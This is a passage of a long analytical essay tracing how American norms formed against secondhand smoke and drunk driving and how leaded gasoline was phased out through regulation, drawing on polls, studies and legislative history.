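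In 1986 Surgeon General C. Everett Koop published a full review of the evidence, which concluded that secondhand smoke causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy non-smokers. It also found that separating smokers from non-smokers who share the same air reduces exposure but does not end it, which undermined the usual compromise of a smoking section. The Environmental Protection Agency classified secondhand smoke as a human carcinogen in December 1992. According to Landman and Glantz (2009), the tobacco industry's political manoeuvres had delayed the classification by two and a half years. The agency's report, published in 1993, estimated that secondhand smoke caused 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among non-smokers. The figure remained contentious, and in a commentary the Independent Institute, an American think tank, complained that critics portray anyone who doubts it as a toady of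 the tobacco lobby.

Public opinion had turned against smoking around non-smokers before the reviews of 1986 and 1992. In a 1983 Gallup poll for the American Lung Association, 82% of non-smokers and 64% of smokers thought that smokers should not smoke around non-smokers and that the smoke was a health hazard to them. Annoyance and a belief in the right to clean air seem to have been enough to start this norm, and Hirayama's study may have strengthened it. The reviews came too late to have caused it and had more influence on the legislation that followed.

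### Bans, place by place

Smoking restrictions began with small spaces. In 1973 the federal aviation regulator ordered domestic airlines to seat smokers and non-smokers separately, and Arizona became the first state to restrict smoking in some public places. The next year regulators confined smokers on interstate buses to the rear 20% of seats, and Connecticut restricted smoking in restaurants. Minnesota required no-smoking areas in buildings open to the public in 1975, and Berkeley became the first city to limit smoking in restaurants in 1977.

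By the mid-1980s, about 80% of Americans lived under a law restricting smoking. The number of communities with restrictions almost quadrupled between 1985 and 1988, to more than 300. Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights in 1990.

Each ban made disapproval easier to see and to express. *From social accessory to societal disapproval* describes how ashtrays in public places once signaled that smoking was acceptable, as smoke-free signs now signal that it isn't. A diner who objected to a smoker in 1970 could cite only her own opinion and could expect an argument. Once there was a sign on the wall, she could point to it or ask the waiter to. In the threshold model, this lowers *c*, the cost of objecting alone, so she will speak up when a smaller share of people openly disapproves. Seeing fewer smokers also weakened people's impression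 that everybody smoked.

Another advantage of local laws was that Berkeley could act without waiting for Congress. Other towns could then see that a restriction was workable, and the Surgeon General's review suggests that the laws may have spread by a kind of contagion.

The norm against smoking near non-smokers had formed by about 1985. Most smokers and most non-smokers supported it in 1983, cigarette consumption per adult had fallen every year since 1973, and most people lived under some restriction on smoking. A ban on smoking in all public places gained majority support much later, with 59% of Americans in favour in a 2011 Gallup poll.

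| Starting date | Year | Years to the norm against smoking near non-smokers (1985) | Years to majority support for a ban in all public places (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass use (first Gallup poll) | 1944 | 41 | 67 |
| Credible evidence of harm to smokers | 1950 | 35 | 61 |
| Trigger (Surgeon General's report) | 1964 | 21 | 47 |

The campaign for non-smokers, counted from Steinfeld's speech in 1971, took about 14 years to reach the same point, less than half the time that had passed since the first solid evidence. Arguments about harm to others probably work faster, but this campaign also began when most of the public already believed smoking was deadly, and nobody knows how it would have done in 1950.

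### California's programme and the 1998 settlement

California was among the first states whose tobacco policy directly targeted social norms. Its health department wanted to push tobacco use out of "the charmed circle of normal, desirable practice". Bars were especially difficult because drinking and smoking went together and customers could choose to go elsewhere. The state's media campaigns therefore featured bar workers, who had to breathe the smoke for a whole shift, and staff visited bar owners and employees to win their support. UC San Diego credits this preparation with making possible the world's first smoke-free bar law, in the late 1990s.

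Californians became unusually willing to restrict smoking. In one round of the federal tobacco survey, tabulated in the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking in public restaurants, hospitals, indoor work*, 80% of them favoured a ban in restaurants, compared with 57.5% of all Americans. The gap was much smaller for hospitals, where 93% of Californians and 87% of all Americans favoured a ban.

It is harder to say how much of this the programme achieved. Between 1992–93 and 1998–99, the share of people who wanted no smoking in at least four of six kinds of place rose by 30% in California and by 23% in the rest of the country. The share nearly doubled among Californian smokers. But California was already well ahead in 1992–93, and the programme was funded by a cigarette tax that voters had approved in 1988, so prices rose as the campaign began.

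In the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, the tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. Almost every state had sued them to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and the other four states settled separately. The companies also had to give up billboards, stop putting cigarette brands on merchandise and limit their sponsorships. Together with an earlier settlement in Minnesota, the agreement made public tens of millions of pages of internal documents, which showed how the companies had created doubt.

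By then most people had turned against the industry. In 1994 seven tobacco executives swore before Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive, and photographs of the scene brought them public ridicule. In a 1997 Harris poll, 92% of Americans thought the companies knew that smoking caused cancer, even if they did not admit it. The settlement was therefore partly a result of public disapproval, though the documents must have deepened that disapproval. States spent much of the money on things other than tobacco control, and only a few ever funded it at the level federal health officials recommended.

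### Two surveys that seem to disagree

Support for smoke-free places kept rising after the settlement. In the UC San Diego study, published in *BMJ Public Health* in June 2026, David Strong and colleagues combined answers from 1.5 million Americans into a scale of willingness to restrict smoking. Support for restrictions was always strongest for hospitals and playgrounds and grew most steadily for indoor places.

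States that scored higher had fewer smokers, but this can't show that the norm reduced smoking. Suppose that 80% of non-smokers and 40% of smokers want a ban in every state, so the norm is the same everywhere. Support would still be 76% in a state where 10% of adults smoke and 68% in one where 30% do. The state with fewer smokers would look more disapproving only because it has more non-smokers. Taxes, education or a local tobacco industry could also affect both smoking and support for bans. The surveys also can't show what started the decline in smoking, because they began in 1992 and, by Gallup's count, smoking had already fallen from 43% in 1972 to 28% in 1989.

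The survey of 23,831 daily smokers in four countries shows a different trend for some of the same years. The share who agreed that society disapproves of smoking rose at first, then fell to 78% by 2013–2015. *Trends in Social Norms Towards Smoking Between 2002 and 2015* also reports that the share who said people important to them believed they should not smoke fell from 89% in 2002 to 82% by the end of the study period. The researchers had expected the opposite, and all four countries were tightening their tobacco policies during this time.

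Both findings can be true, because Strong and colleagues asked the whole population where smoking should be allowed, whereas the four-country survey asked smokers what they thought others felt. Smokers may have reported less disapproval partly because quitters had left the sample, and partly because successful bans had moved smokers to pavements and doorways, where fewer people were around to object. The researchers considered several explanations and could not settle on one. Still, 78% is a large majority, so the norm that smokers perceived had weakened but not disappeared.

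### Taxes, laws and norms as causes

Adult smoking in the US fell from 42.4% in 1965 (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025*, 2026) to 9.1% in 2025, the latest official estimate (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, *Early Release of Selected Estimates*, 2026). The rate fell by an average of a little over half a percentage point a year for sixty years. *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reasonably credits taxes, higher prices, bans, education campaigns and the loss of social acceptability, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

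One episode isolates the effect of publicity fairly well. In 1967 the lawyer John Banzhaf persuaded federal regulators that broadcasters who carried cigarette advertisements must also carry anti-smoking messages. The three national networks aired 1,300 of them in 1968. Cigarettes smoked per adult fell about 5%, from 4,197 in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970. When the broadcast advertising ban took effect in 1971, the networks no longer had to run the anti-smoking messages, and consumption rose again. Publicity could evidently change behaviour within a few years, but no norm was yet strong enough to keep consumption down once the messages stopped.

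Blizzard argues that the greatest successes came from restricting where companies could advertise and where people could smoke. The steady fall in Gallup's figures began just after the advertising ban, the first public smoking restrictions and the non-smokers' movement, so the dates can't separate the effect of the laws from that of changing norms. In the 1990s, a large federal trial spent about $117 million over seven years helping 17 states promote smoke-free places, counter tobacco advertising, limit sales to minors and raise taxes. Smoking fell modestly further in those states than in the others, but because the states did all of these things together, it's impossible to tell which one worked.

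Taxes reduce smoking even among people who see nothing wrong with it, but they probably don't explain the whole decline. A cigarette tax takes a larger share of a poor smoker's income, so if price were the main cause, poorer smokers would probably have quit at higher rates. Smoking was common in every class in 1964, but today it is concentrated among the poor.

Laws and norms most likely strengthened each other. Public disapproval made it safe for legislators to restrict smoking, since even most smokers agreed in 1983 that they should not smoke around others. People then learned from the restrictions what was expected of them. Studies that compare similar places before and after a ban can test this effect of laws on norms better than a national history can.

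Some of the recent decline in smoking may be due more to e-cigarettes replacing cigarettes than to disapproval of smoking. *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults* (Agaku, 2026) reports that 3.4% of Americans aged 18 to 24 smoked cigarettes in 2024, while 14.8% used e-cigarettes. A study summarised in *Trends in social norms toward cigarette smoking and e-cigarette use* (Connections, 2025) found that young Americans turned further against cigarettes between 2015 and 2021 but were less consistent about e-cigarettes. A norm against one product evidently doesn't automatically extend to a substitute, even when both deliver nicotine.

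### Stigma and class

Smoking is increasingly concentrated among people with the least money and education. According to Agaku, 2.9% of adults who had been to graduate school smoked in 2024, compared with 28.7% of those whose highest qualification was a high-school equivalency certificate. The rate was 15.8% among people with low incomes and 5.6% among those with high incomes.

This may be partly because people take their norms from those around them. Someone with a graduate degree may know hardly any smokers, so smoking would stand out. In the four-country survey, about 55% of daily smokers said that most of their five closest friends smoked. Smoking can therefore be ordinary among many smokers' friends even when national disapproval is strong.

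Disapproval may still help such smokers to quit. Schoenaker, Brennan and colleagues (2018), in *Anti-smoking social norms are associated with increased cessation behaviours*, surveyed 1,348 Australian smokers and contacted them again a week later. The researchers asked about disapproval from family and friends, embarrassment at being a smoker, and living with someone who had tried to quit. Among both poorer and better-off smokers, those who reported stronger norms against smoking also took more steps towards quitting. But a week is too short to show who stopped for good, and the smokers most likely to feel embarrassed may already have been the most eager to quit.

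As Voigt noted, the stigma now falls mostly on people with fewer resources to quit, some of whom hide the habit or avoid asking for help. Non-smokers' campaigns could have limited their disapproval to smoking near others. Smokers can avoid that disapproval by stepping outside, but they cannot escape disapproval of smokers in general that way.

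## The historical record on drunk driving

The norm against drunk driving formed slowly, even though a drunk driver, unlike a cigarette, can kill someone immediately. Americans tolerated drunk driving for about forty years after researchers had measured the danger. Much of the change then came in two short bursts, one after 1980 and the other after 1988.

### A known danger

Science Serving Society dates the first laws specifically on drinking and driving to just before the First World War. In 1938, Holcomb's study in Evanston, Illinois, showed that drivers hospitalized after a crash had been drinking far more often than other drivers on the road.

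*How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving* (Lerner, 2019) describes drinking and driving after cars had become common and Prohibition had ended. Brewers advertised drinking as part of the good life. As the suburbs grew in the 1950s, people who might once have taken public transport home from a city bar drove instead. Young men treated drunk driving almost as a rite of passage. Drunk drivers who killed someone often pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour or a traffic violation, and police and prosecutors would describe the victim as having been "in the wrong place at the wrong time".

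People saw alcohol as a major cause of crashes from the beginning, according to the encyclopedia entry *Drinking and Driving*, so ignorance was not the main obstacle to a norm against drunk driving. But Yanovitzky (2000), in *Mass Media, Social Control, and Health Behavior Change*, writes that until 1960 Americans commonly treated these crashes as accidents or as errors by unskilled drivers. In the 1960s, reformers pressed manufacturers to build cars that would protect even reckless drivers. Neither the view of crashes as accidents or errors nor the focus on car design gave people much reason to disapprove of drivers who drank.

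In 1968 William Haddon and Benjamin Kelley estimated in a federal report that alcohol was involved in 800,000 crashes a year and led to 25,000 deaths. In the early 1970s the new National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) organised police crackdowns in 35 communities, and night-time crashes fell in 12 of them. By the mid-1970s officials, police and researchers regarded drunk driving as a major problem, but newspapers hardly covered it.

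### Victims with names

In 1980 a drunk driver with several previous convictions killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner as she walked beside a road in California. Her mother, Candy, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD). At a traffic safety conference that year, she described a girl's death and revealed only at the end that the girl was her daughter. Reporters ran out of the room to call their photographers. A drunk driver had also paralysed the baby daughter of another early campaigner, Cindi Lamb of Maryland.

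Drunk drivers with previous convictions had been killing children for decades, so Cary's death alone can't explain the reaction. Doris Aiken, a journalist, had founded a similar group before MADD, Remove Intoxicated Drivers, in 1978 after a drunk driver killed two teenagers in New York State, but it never became as prominent.

Yanovitzky collects several explanations for MADD's success. The name invoked the moral authority of mothers, whom people saw as standing outside politics. The story gave journalists a villain, a hero and a demand that legislators could meet. Officials who had worked on the problem for years welcomed a group that could get the public's attention. MADD also blamed the "killer drunk" rather than alcohol, so the drinks industry could support the campaign. Newspapers could join in without fear of losing advertisers, while magazines that covered smoking did face that risk.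 These explanations are all plausible, but we can't tell from a single success which of them mattered.

The public also blamed drivers rather than the companies that sold them alcohol. In a 1993 poll, 84% of Americans opposed making alcohol manufacturers and retailers liable for drunk-driving crashes. Lerner reports that the industry, despite its goodwill, vehemently opposed a higher drinking age and lower alcohol limits for drivers, both of which threatened sales.

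MADD's campaign put harm to others first, as the non-smokers' movement had. But *Prevention of Drinking and Driving* (Hingson, 1996) reports that only 39% of the people killed in crashes involving a drinking driver in 1995 were someone other than that driver. The rest were the drinking drivers themselves, who attracted much less sympathy.

Bereaved parents campaigned against drunk driving, as others now do over AI products. Besides telling their stories, they monitored how courts decided drunk-driving cases through Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), so lenient judges could expect scrutiny. MADD also graded states on their laws and sent witnesses to legislative hearings. By 1985 it had 360 chapters and was active in every state. States passed more than 2,000 laws against drunk driving between 1982 and the mid-1990s, and Hingson credits MADD with an important part in many of them. In 1984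 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied.

Opinion moved quickly too. National newspapers went from almost no coverage of drunk driving in 1978 to about 30 stories a month in 1984. The share of adults who told pollsters they were very concerned about it rose from 67% in 1979 to 91% in 1982, so two thirds were already very concerned before MADD existed. The movement may have worked mainly by showing people that most others shared their concern, as the economists did in Riyadh, but the pollsters didn't ask people how concerned they thought others were.

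The best early evidence of a changing norm comes from Massachusetts. *Effects of Legislative Reform to Reduce Drunken Driving and Alcohol-related Traffic Fatalities* (Hingson, Howland and Levenson, 1988) reports annual surveys of drivers in the state from 1981 to 1985. The share who would not care at all if their best friends learned that they had been arrested for drunk driving fell from 25% to 12%. The share who had driven after five or more drinks in the past month fell from 18% to 6%. Some of the second drop could reflect growing reluctance to admit it, but crashes also fell. Nationally, fatal single-vehicle crashes at night, the kind most likely to involve alcohol, fell by 20% between 1980 and 1985. In Massachusetts and many other states, the decline began before the major legal changes.

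### The stall of the mid-1980s

The first burst of activism and news coverage lasted about five years. The number of new citizens' groups peaked in 1983, and news coverage fell sharply after 1984. In 1986 fatal single-vehicle crashes at night rose by 7% overall and by 17% among teenage drivers, while other fatal crashes rose by 3%.

Hingson and colleagues thought progress was fading because people had stopped talking about the problem and had noticed how rarely the police caught drunk drivers. In their New England surveys, drivers received about three drunk-driving tickets for every 1,000 trips they made after five or more drinks. In Britain, casualties had likewise fallen after the Road Safety Act of 1967 and then gradually risen again. If they were right, the new norm against drunk driving was still too weak in 1985 to last without news coverage.

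The stall may have other causes. Maine passed strict drunk-driving laws in 1981, and fatal crashes at night fell by a third in the first year but returned to their old level by the third year. Meanwhile, the state police had shifted their attention away from speeding, and speeding arrests had dropped from 31,000 a year to 10,000. When the police cracked down on speeding in 1985, fatal crashes fell again. So faster driving, rather than a fading norm, probably explains some of the rebound in Maine.

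The economy matters as well. *What Caused the Decrease?*, a study prepared for NHTSA, cites evidence that alcohol-related deaths rise when more people have jobs, presumably because they have more money for petrol and drink. The United States was in recession in 1981–82 and again in 1990–91, so the weak economy contributed somewhat to both periods of rapid progress.

### A modest request

In late 1988 Jay Winsten and his colleagues at Harvard's public health school launched a campaign to popularise the "designated driver", a Scandinavian idea in which one member of a group stays sober and drives the others home. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Harvard Alcohol Project* describes how the staff spent 25 working weeks in Hollywood and met 250 people individually. They asked writers for a line or two of dialogue rather than whole episodes. Over four years, the subject appeared in the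 scripts of more than 160 prime-time programmes, including *Cheers* and *L.A. Law*. The three big networks also broadcast advertisements for the idea.

MADD had told people not to drive drunk, and the designated-driver campaign gave them an alternative that required little sacrifice. Most of the group could go on drinking, and the driver gave up alcohol for only one night. Judging by the models, a norm that requires so little should spread easily. Nobody stood to lose money from it, either. The idea also made objecting less awkward, because asking "who's driving?" before the first round is much easier than telling a friend at midnight that he is too drunk to drive.

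By 1991, 37% of Americans told pollsters they had served as a designated driver, and the term had entered a dictionary. Alcohol-related traffic deaths, meaning those in crashes where a driver or pedestrian had been drinking, fell 25%, from 23,641 in 1988 to 17,699 in 1992, while other traffic deaths fell 5%. Hingson reports 25,165 alcohol-related deaths in 1982 and 17,274 in 1995, so about three quarters of the decline over those thirteen years came between 1988 and 1992. Deaths not involving alcohol rose from 18,780 in 1982 to 24,524 in 1995, so safer cars and seat belts cannot be the main explanation.

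It is uncertain how much of this the campaign achieved. The main evaluation comes from its own organisers, in an excerpt from a case study co-written by a professor at the same school. The excerpt acknowledges that there was no control group. Television reached the whole country at once, so there was no unexposed area to use as a comparison. States were also passing new laws and enforcing them more strictly during these years.

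Roadside surveys provide better evidence because they rely on breath tests rather than memory. NHTSA sponsored surveys in which researchers stopped a national sample of drivers on weekend nights. The share of drivers with alcohol in their blood fell from 25.9% in 1986 to 16.9% in 1996. Over the same period, the share who described themselves as designated drivers rose from 5% to 24.7%, although about a third of the designated drivers in 1996 had drunk some alcohol.

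The decline had started well before the campaign. *Latest Approaches to Preventing Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* reports that the share of drivers with alcohol in their blood fell by 53% between the first such survey, in 1973, and the one in 1996, which implies a share of about 36% in 1973. The share therefore fell by roughly 2.5% a year up to 1986 and by a little over 4% a year afterwards. The campaign may well have sped up the decline.

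### What high school seniors thought of it

Patrick O'Malley and Lloyd Johnston (1999) used annual national surveys of high school seniors to track both behaviour and disapproval. In 1984, 31% of seniors had driven after drinking in the previous two weeks. That share fell to 19% by 1991 and 16% in 1995, then rose to 19% in 1997. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Drop in Teens’ Drunk Driving May Be Over*, progress stopped around 1992, and the small rise after 1995 was not statistically significant.

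The share of the seniors who expected their friends to strongly disapprove of their driving after one or two drinks rose from 30% in 1984 to 48% by 1993. The Orange County Register's *After 20-Year Decline, Uptick Seen in Teen Drinking and Driving* (1999) reports that the figure then stayed at about half for five years.

This is the closest the American record comes to measuring an injunctive norm every year. As expected of a norm, perceived disapproval and behaviour changed over the same years and stopped changing at nearly the same time. O'Malley and Johnston thought the decline in drinking and driving might be largely due to its becoming less socially acceptable. They can't rule out that publicity caused both trends, or that students who stopped driving after drinking chose friends who disapproved of it.

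O'Malley attributed the halt to "generational forgetting". Teenagers in the 1980s had heard constantly about drunk driving, but those who reached driving age in the mid-1990s had not. A norm among teenagers lasts only if each year's new teenagers adopt it.

### When the norm formed

A reasonable early date for the norm against drunk driving is 1985. By then, about nine in ten adults had been very concerned about drunk driving for three years, and the night-time crashes most likely to involve alcohol had fallen by a fifth. A more cautious date is 1992, after the stall had ended and deaths had fallen sharply.

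| Starting date | Year | Years to 1985 | Years to 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass use (cars common and alcohol legal again) | 1933 | 52 | 59 |
| Credible evidence of harm | 1938 | 47 | 54 |
| Trigger (founding of MADD) | 1980 | 5 | 12 |

The norm against smoking near non-smokers took 21 years to form from its trigger and 35 from the first solid evidence. The norm against drunk driving therefore looks much faster when counted from the trigger, but slower when counted from the evidence. Campaigners who cite MADD as proof that a norm can change in five years leave out the 42 years between the first solid evidence and MADD. If the evidence became solid only with the federal report of 1968, the norm took 17 to 24 years from the evidence.

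### Separating law from norm

States raised the drinking age at different times, which makes the effect of raising it easier to isolate than that of most laws. In states that raised it to 21 in the early 1980s, alcohol-related deaths among drivers of the affected ages fell by 10–15% compared with states that did not. *Preventing Impaired Driving* counts 29 studies of such increases, 20 of which found significant declines in crashes and deaths among people under 21.

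But the total improvement among young drivers was far larger. NHTSA's *Decline In Youth Alcohol-Related Fatalities Attributed To Four Factors* (2001) reports that the number of drinking drivers under 21 in fatal crashes fell by 61% between 1982 and 1998. Drinking and driving also declined in states where the drinking age had been 21 all along.

Canada provides stronger evidence for the same point. The share of fatally injured Canadian drivers aged 16 to 19 who had been drinking fell from 67% in 1982 to 39% in 1997, even though the provinces kept their drinking ages at 18 or 19 and nearly all of the laws banning any alcohol for young drivers came after 1993. *What Caused the Decrease?* calls the trends in the two countries virtually identical and concludes that much of the American decline must also have had other causes. These could include laws for drivers of all ages. Canadians could also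 watch American television, which may have influenced them.

The Transportation Research Board also describes large falls in drinking and driving in Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden over the decade to 1993, for reasons that differed from country to country. MADD may have triggered the decline in the United States, but the declines elsewhere evidently had other causes.

Some laws worked by deterrence, without relying on a social norm. Under administrative licence suspension, police take the licence of a driver over the limit without waiting for a court, which gives drivers a reason to stay sober whatever their friends think. In a national comparison, fatal crashes fell by 5% with these laws and by 2% with other kinds, such as mandatory jail.

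The effect of the lower alcohol limit is harder to interpret. Most states set the limit at 0.10% alcohol in the blood, which Hingson and colleagues equate with four or five drinks on an empty stomach. Some later lowered it to 0.08%. In the first five states to do so, the share of fatal crashes in which a driver at or above 0.08% died fell by 16% more than in neighbouring states. For drivers at 0.15% or above, it fell by 18% more, although they had already been over the old limit. Perhaps people took the new limit as a sign that drunk driving had become less acceptable. But all five states also had licence suspension, which three had introduced within a year of the lower limit, and their residents may already have been more worried about drunk driving.

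Massachusetts introduced a 0.08% limit and licence suspension together in 1994. Hingson reports telephone surveys from before and after.

| Massachusetts survey answers | 1993 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Could drive safely after four or more drinks | 24% | 15% |
| Could drive legally after more than four drinks | 18% | 9% |
| Drunk drivers would lose their licence before trial | 47% | 71% |
| Drove after four or more drinks in the past month | 9% | 4% |

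The largest change was in the punishment people expected, which fits the idea that the law worked through fear. But the share of people who thought they could drive safely after four drinks also fell. The law didn't change how alcohol affects driving, so people seem to have taken it as information about the danger. The questions didn't cover what friends or neighbours would think, so they can't show whether the law changed the norm. There was also no comparison state, so the changes may have had other causes.

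Yanovitzky tried to separate the effects of laws and social disapproval using national data for 1978–1995. Laws and enforcement were associated with less drunk driving only among drivers aged 18 to 34, and rising disapproval only among those aged 35 and over. The evidence is weak because it rests on 17 yearly observations and uses high school seniors' disapproval of binge drinking as a proxy for the public's disapproval of drunk driving. Grube and Voas (1996) found nearly the reverse for young people, whose drinking and driving depended more on their friends' approval and the physical danger than on fear of arrest.

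### The plateau and the heavy drinkers

Alcohol-related deaths stayed at about 17,000 a year for several years after 1992, then fell gradually to 11,731 in 2014. Surveys of adults show a similarly slow decline in driving after drinking. *Twelve-Month Prevalence and Changes in Driving After Drinking* (Chou, Grant and colleagues, 2006) reports that 3.7% of adults drove after drinking in 1991–92 and 2.9% did ten years later.

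Most of the early progress came from social drinkers. Between 1973 and 1996, the roadside surveys recorded the steepest fall among drivers with less than 0.05% alcohol in their blood, who were the least dangerous of those who had been drinking. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health says that problem drinkers were highly resistant to change and still are. Someone dependent on alcohol can't easily take a turn as the sober driver, and someone who drinks alone has nobody to take turns with.

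Heavy drinkers may also have friends who see nothing wrong with drunk driving, just as many smokers have friends who see nothing wrong with smoking. In the Massachusetts surveys of 1985 and 1986, 70% of the people who most often drove after heavy drinking strongly opposed the state's drunk-driving law, compared with 9% of those who never did so. The first group had only 30 people, but the gap is very wide. The norm also reached some communities later than others. From 1973 to 1996, the share of drivers with alcohol in their blood fell by 55% among white Americans and by 40% among black Americans, but more than doubled among Hispanic Americans.

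Physically preventing repeat offenders from driving drunk may work better than disapproval. An ignition interlock, which stops a car from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol, reduces repeat offences while it is installed, though they may rise again after it is removed. But most drivers in fatal alcohol-related crashes had no previous conviction, so measures against known offenders can't solve the whole problem.

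Teenagers made further progress after the pause that worried O'Malley. According to CDC figures, the share of high school students aged 16 and over who drank and drove was stable from 1991 to 1997, then fell to 10.3% by 2011, less than half the 1991 level. But their friends may not have become much stricter. In a survey by MADD (2022), 72% of teenagers said their parents would strongly disapprove of their driving while impaired, and 48% said the same of their friends.

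Opponents of further restrictions also became better organised. In 2000 a spokesman for the American Beverage Institute complained that existing rules were turning responsible social drinkers into outcasts. The resulting norm is against driving drunk, but many Americans still accept driving after a drink or two. Nearly every state has kept its blood alcohol limit at 0.08%, while some countries use 0.02%.

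Lerner puts American drunk-driving deaths at about 10,500 a year as of 2017. Federal statistics show about 12,400 in 2023, counting only crashes in which a driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or higher. The stigma has lasted four decades, but deaths have recently gone up again.

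## The historical record on leaded gasoline

Americans stopped using leaded gasoline in their cars, apparently without coming to disapprove of drivers who used it. Smokers and drinkers had to change their own habits, partly under pressure from the people around them, but with gasoline, regulators changed the fuel and carmakers changed the cars. The case therefore tests whether ending a harm requires a consumer norm.

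### The scandal of 1924

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline made engines run more smoothly and powerfully. It was also the cheapest way to raise octane, which keeps fuel from igniting too early. Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923 under the name Ethyl.

Workers who made the concentrated compound soon began to die. *A century of tragedy* (Kovarik, 2021) describes two dozen men at a New Jersey refinery who became disoriented and then violent in October 1924. Six died there and 11 at other plants, although EPA Journal's *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985) puts the total at 15. Newspapers adopted the workers' name for the fuel, "loony gas". New York's Board of Health banned the fuel, and in May 1925 sales stopped nationwide while the Surgeon General investigated.

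At a federal conference that month, the companies treated the deaths as a problem of refinery safety and argued that lead diluted more than a thousand times could not hurt the public. Yandell Henderson, a Yale expert on poison gas, had estimated that 30 tons of lead dust would fall on New York's Fifth Avenue every year. The Public Health Service cancelled a second day of hearings, which would have covered alternatives such as ethanol.

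The Surgeon General gave a committee seven months to study the question. Its members admitted this was too short for slow lead poisoning to show up in their test subjects, but they found "no good grounds" for a ban. They also warned that widespread use might prove harmful and asked for further research, which Congress never funded, according to The Nation's *Timeline*. Sales resumed in 1926, and by 1936 about 90% of American gasoline contained lead.

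The people who died in 1924 had all handled the concentrate. Their deaths were followed by headlines and a ban, and must have looked like the trigger for a norm against leaded gasoline, but the industry then made its plants safer. Pedestrians breathed far smaller amounts of lead, and nobody could name one whom exhaust fumes had killed.

For the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research on leaded fuel, an approach that tobacco companies also adopted in the 1950s. Its best-known scientist was Robert Kehoe, whom the companies had hired in 1924 to study hazards at a plant. In 1927 the Surgeon General set a voluntary limit of 3 cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon, which was already the most that refiners used. The limit rose to 4 in 1958, on the grounds that the average American's blood lead had not measurably increased.

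### Patterson and Needleman

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the problem by accident when lead from gasoline kept contaminating the samples he was using to measure lead isotopes. He built a clean room to keep it out. In 1965 he published a paper arguing that the lead levels people regarded as normal were largely man-made, and that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

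If Patterson was right, an average blood lead level was little reassurance, because everyone had been exposed. Studies of smoking had faced a similar problem in London, where almost all the men without lung cancer smoked too. Patterson's paper was good evidence of contamination, but it did not show how much harm ordinary exposure did.

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, looked for that harm in children. He used the lead in their shed milk teeth as a record of past exposure, which a single blood test can't provide. In his 1979 study, children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests, and teachers more often described them as distractible. The study alone could not show that lead caused these differences, because children exposed to more lead may also differ in their homes and schooling.

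Kovarik reports that the lead industry attacked both men and claimed their research was fraudulent. In the early 1990s, Needleman's university and federal officials investigated a complaint against him and found no scientific misconduct. Later research supported the link between lead and lower IQ.

The industry also took advantage of the fact that lead comes from many sources. An executive of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, claimed that in over 60 years nobody had found anyone harmed by lead in the general atmosphere. Bernard Goldstein, head of research at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), replied in EPA Journal that a poisoned child usually had lead from paint, water and food as well. Gasoline made such a child sicker, but no one could blame it for the whole illness. A campaign against leaded gasoline therefore could not have a victim like Cari Lightner, whose death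 had a single obvious cause.

### The catalytic converter

The catalytic converter, a device for controlling other pollutants, first drove lead out of gasoline. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in the carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides from car exhaust. General Motors agreed that year to fit catalytic converters, which use metals such as platinum to turn these gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins the converter, so a car that has one needs unleaded fuel.

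In January 1973 the EPA ordered larger service stations to offer an unleaded grade by July 1974. Most new American cars had catalytic converters starting with the 1975 model year. The regulations also required these cars to have a narrow fuel inlet that only the nozzle of an unleaded pump would fit.

Later in 1973, the EPA issued a separate rule limiting lead in gasoline to protect health. In the announcement, the agency acknowledged that paint was a primary cause of lead poisoning in children but called gasoline a significant source that it could readily control (EPA, 1973). The Ethyl Corporation sued, and an appeals court overturned the limits as arbitrary in January 1975 (ELR, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, 1975). The court reversed itself in 1976, and the legal news site JD Supra calls the case the foundation of the EPA's authority to regulate under uncertainty.

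While the lawyers argued about children's health, dealers were already selling cars that needed unleaded fuel. The converter rule worked even for drivers who thought lead was harmless, because they only had to replace their old cars eventually. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes about 36% of the fall in gasoline lead between 1979 and 1988 to limits on refineries. Most of the rest came from the replacement of older cars.

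### Lower limits and lead trading

The limits on refineries still sped up the decline in lead use. Newell and Rogers report that by 1981 lead use had already fallen to the level that car replacement alone would have reached by about 1987. The EPA then tightened the rules several times.

| In force from | Limit in grams of lead per gallon | Gasoline it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1973, before any limit | About 2 in practice | All |
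| 1980 | 0.5 (large refineries) | Average of leaded and unleaded |
| Late 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded only |
| January 1996 | Ban on sale for road vehicles | All |

The 1982 limit was no looser than the previous one, though it appears looser. Under the old rule, a refiner who sold more unleaded gasoline could put more lead into each leaded gallon and keep the same average. The new rule prevented this.

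From 1982 refiners could also trade lead credits. For example, a refinery that made a million gallons with 1.3 grams of lead per gallon, 200,000 grams over the limit in total, could buy credits for the excess from a refinery that made a million gallons with 0.9 grams per gallon. Credits initially cost less than a cent per gram, so these would have cost under $2,000. In 1985 the EPA let refiners earn credits by cutting lead early and save them for use until the end of 1987. Newell and Rogers conclude that trading and saving credits lowered the industry's costs by hundreds of millions of dollars.

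Trading credits also helped the rules survive politically. In 1981 the Reagan administration considered relaxing them. Some large refiners had already invested in making high-octane gasoline without lead, and they stood to lose if competitors could keep using lead cheaply. Small refiners could not afford the equipment, but they could buy credits. The industry had once defended lead, but it was now more divided than the tobacco industry ever was.

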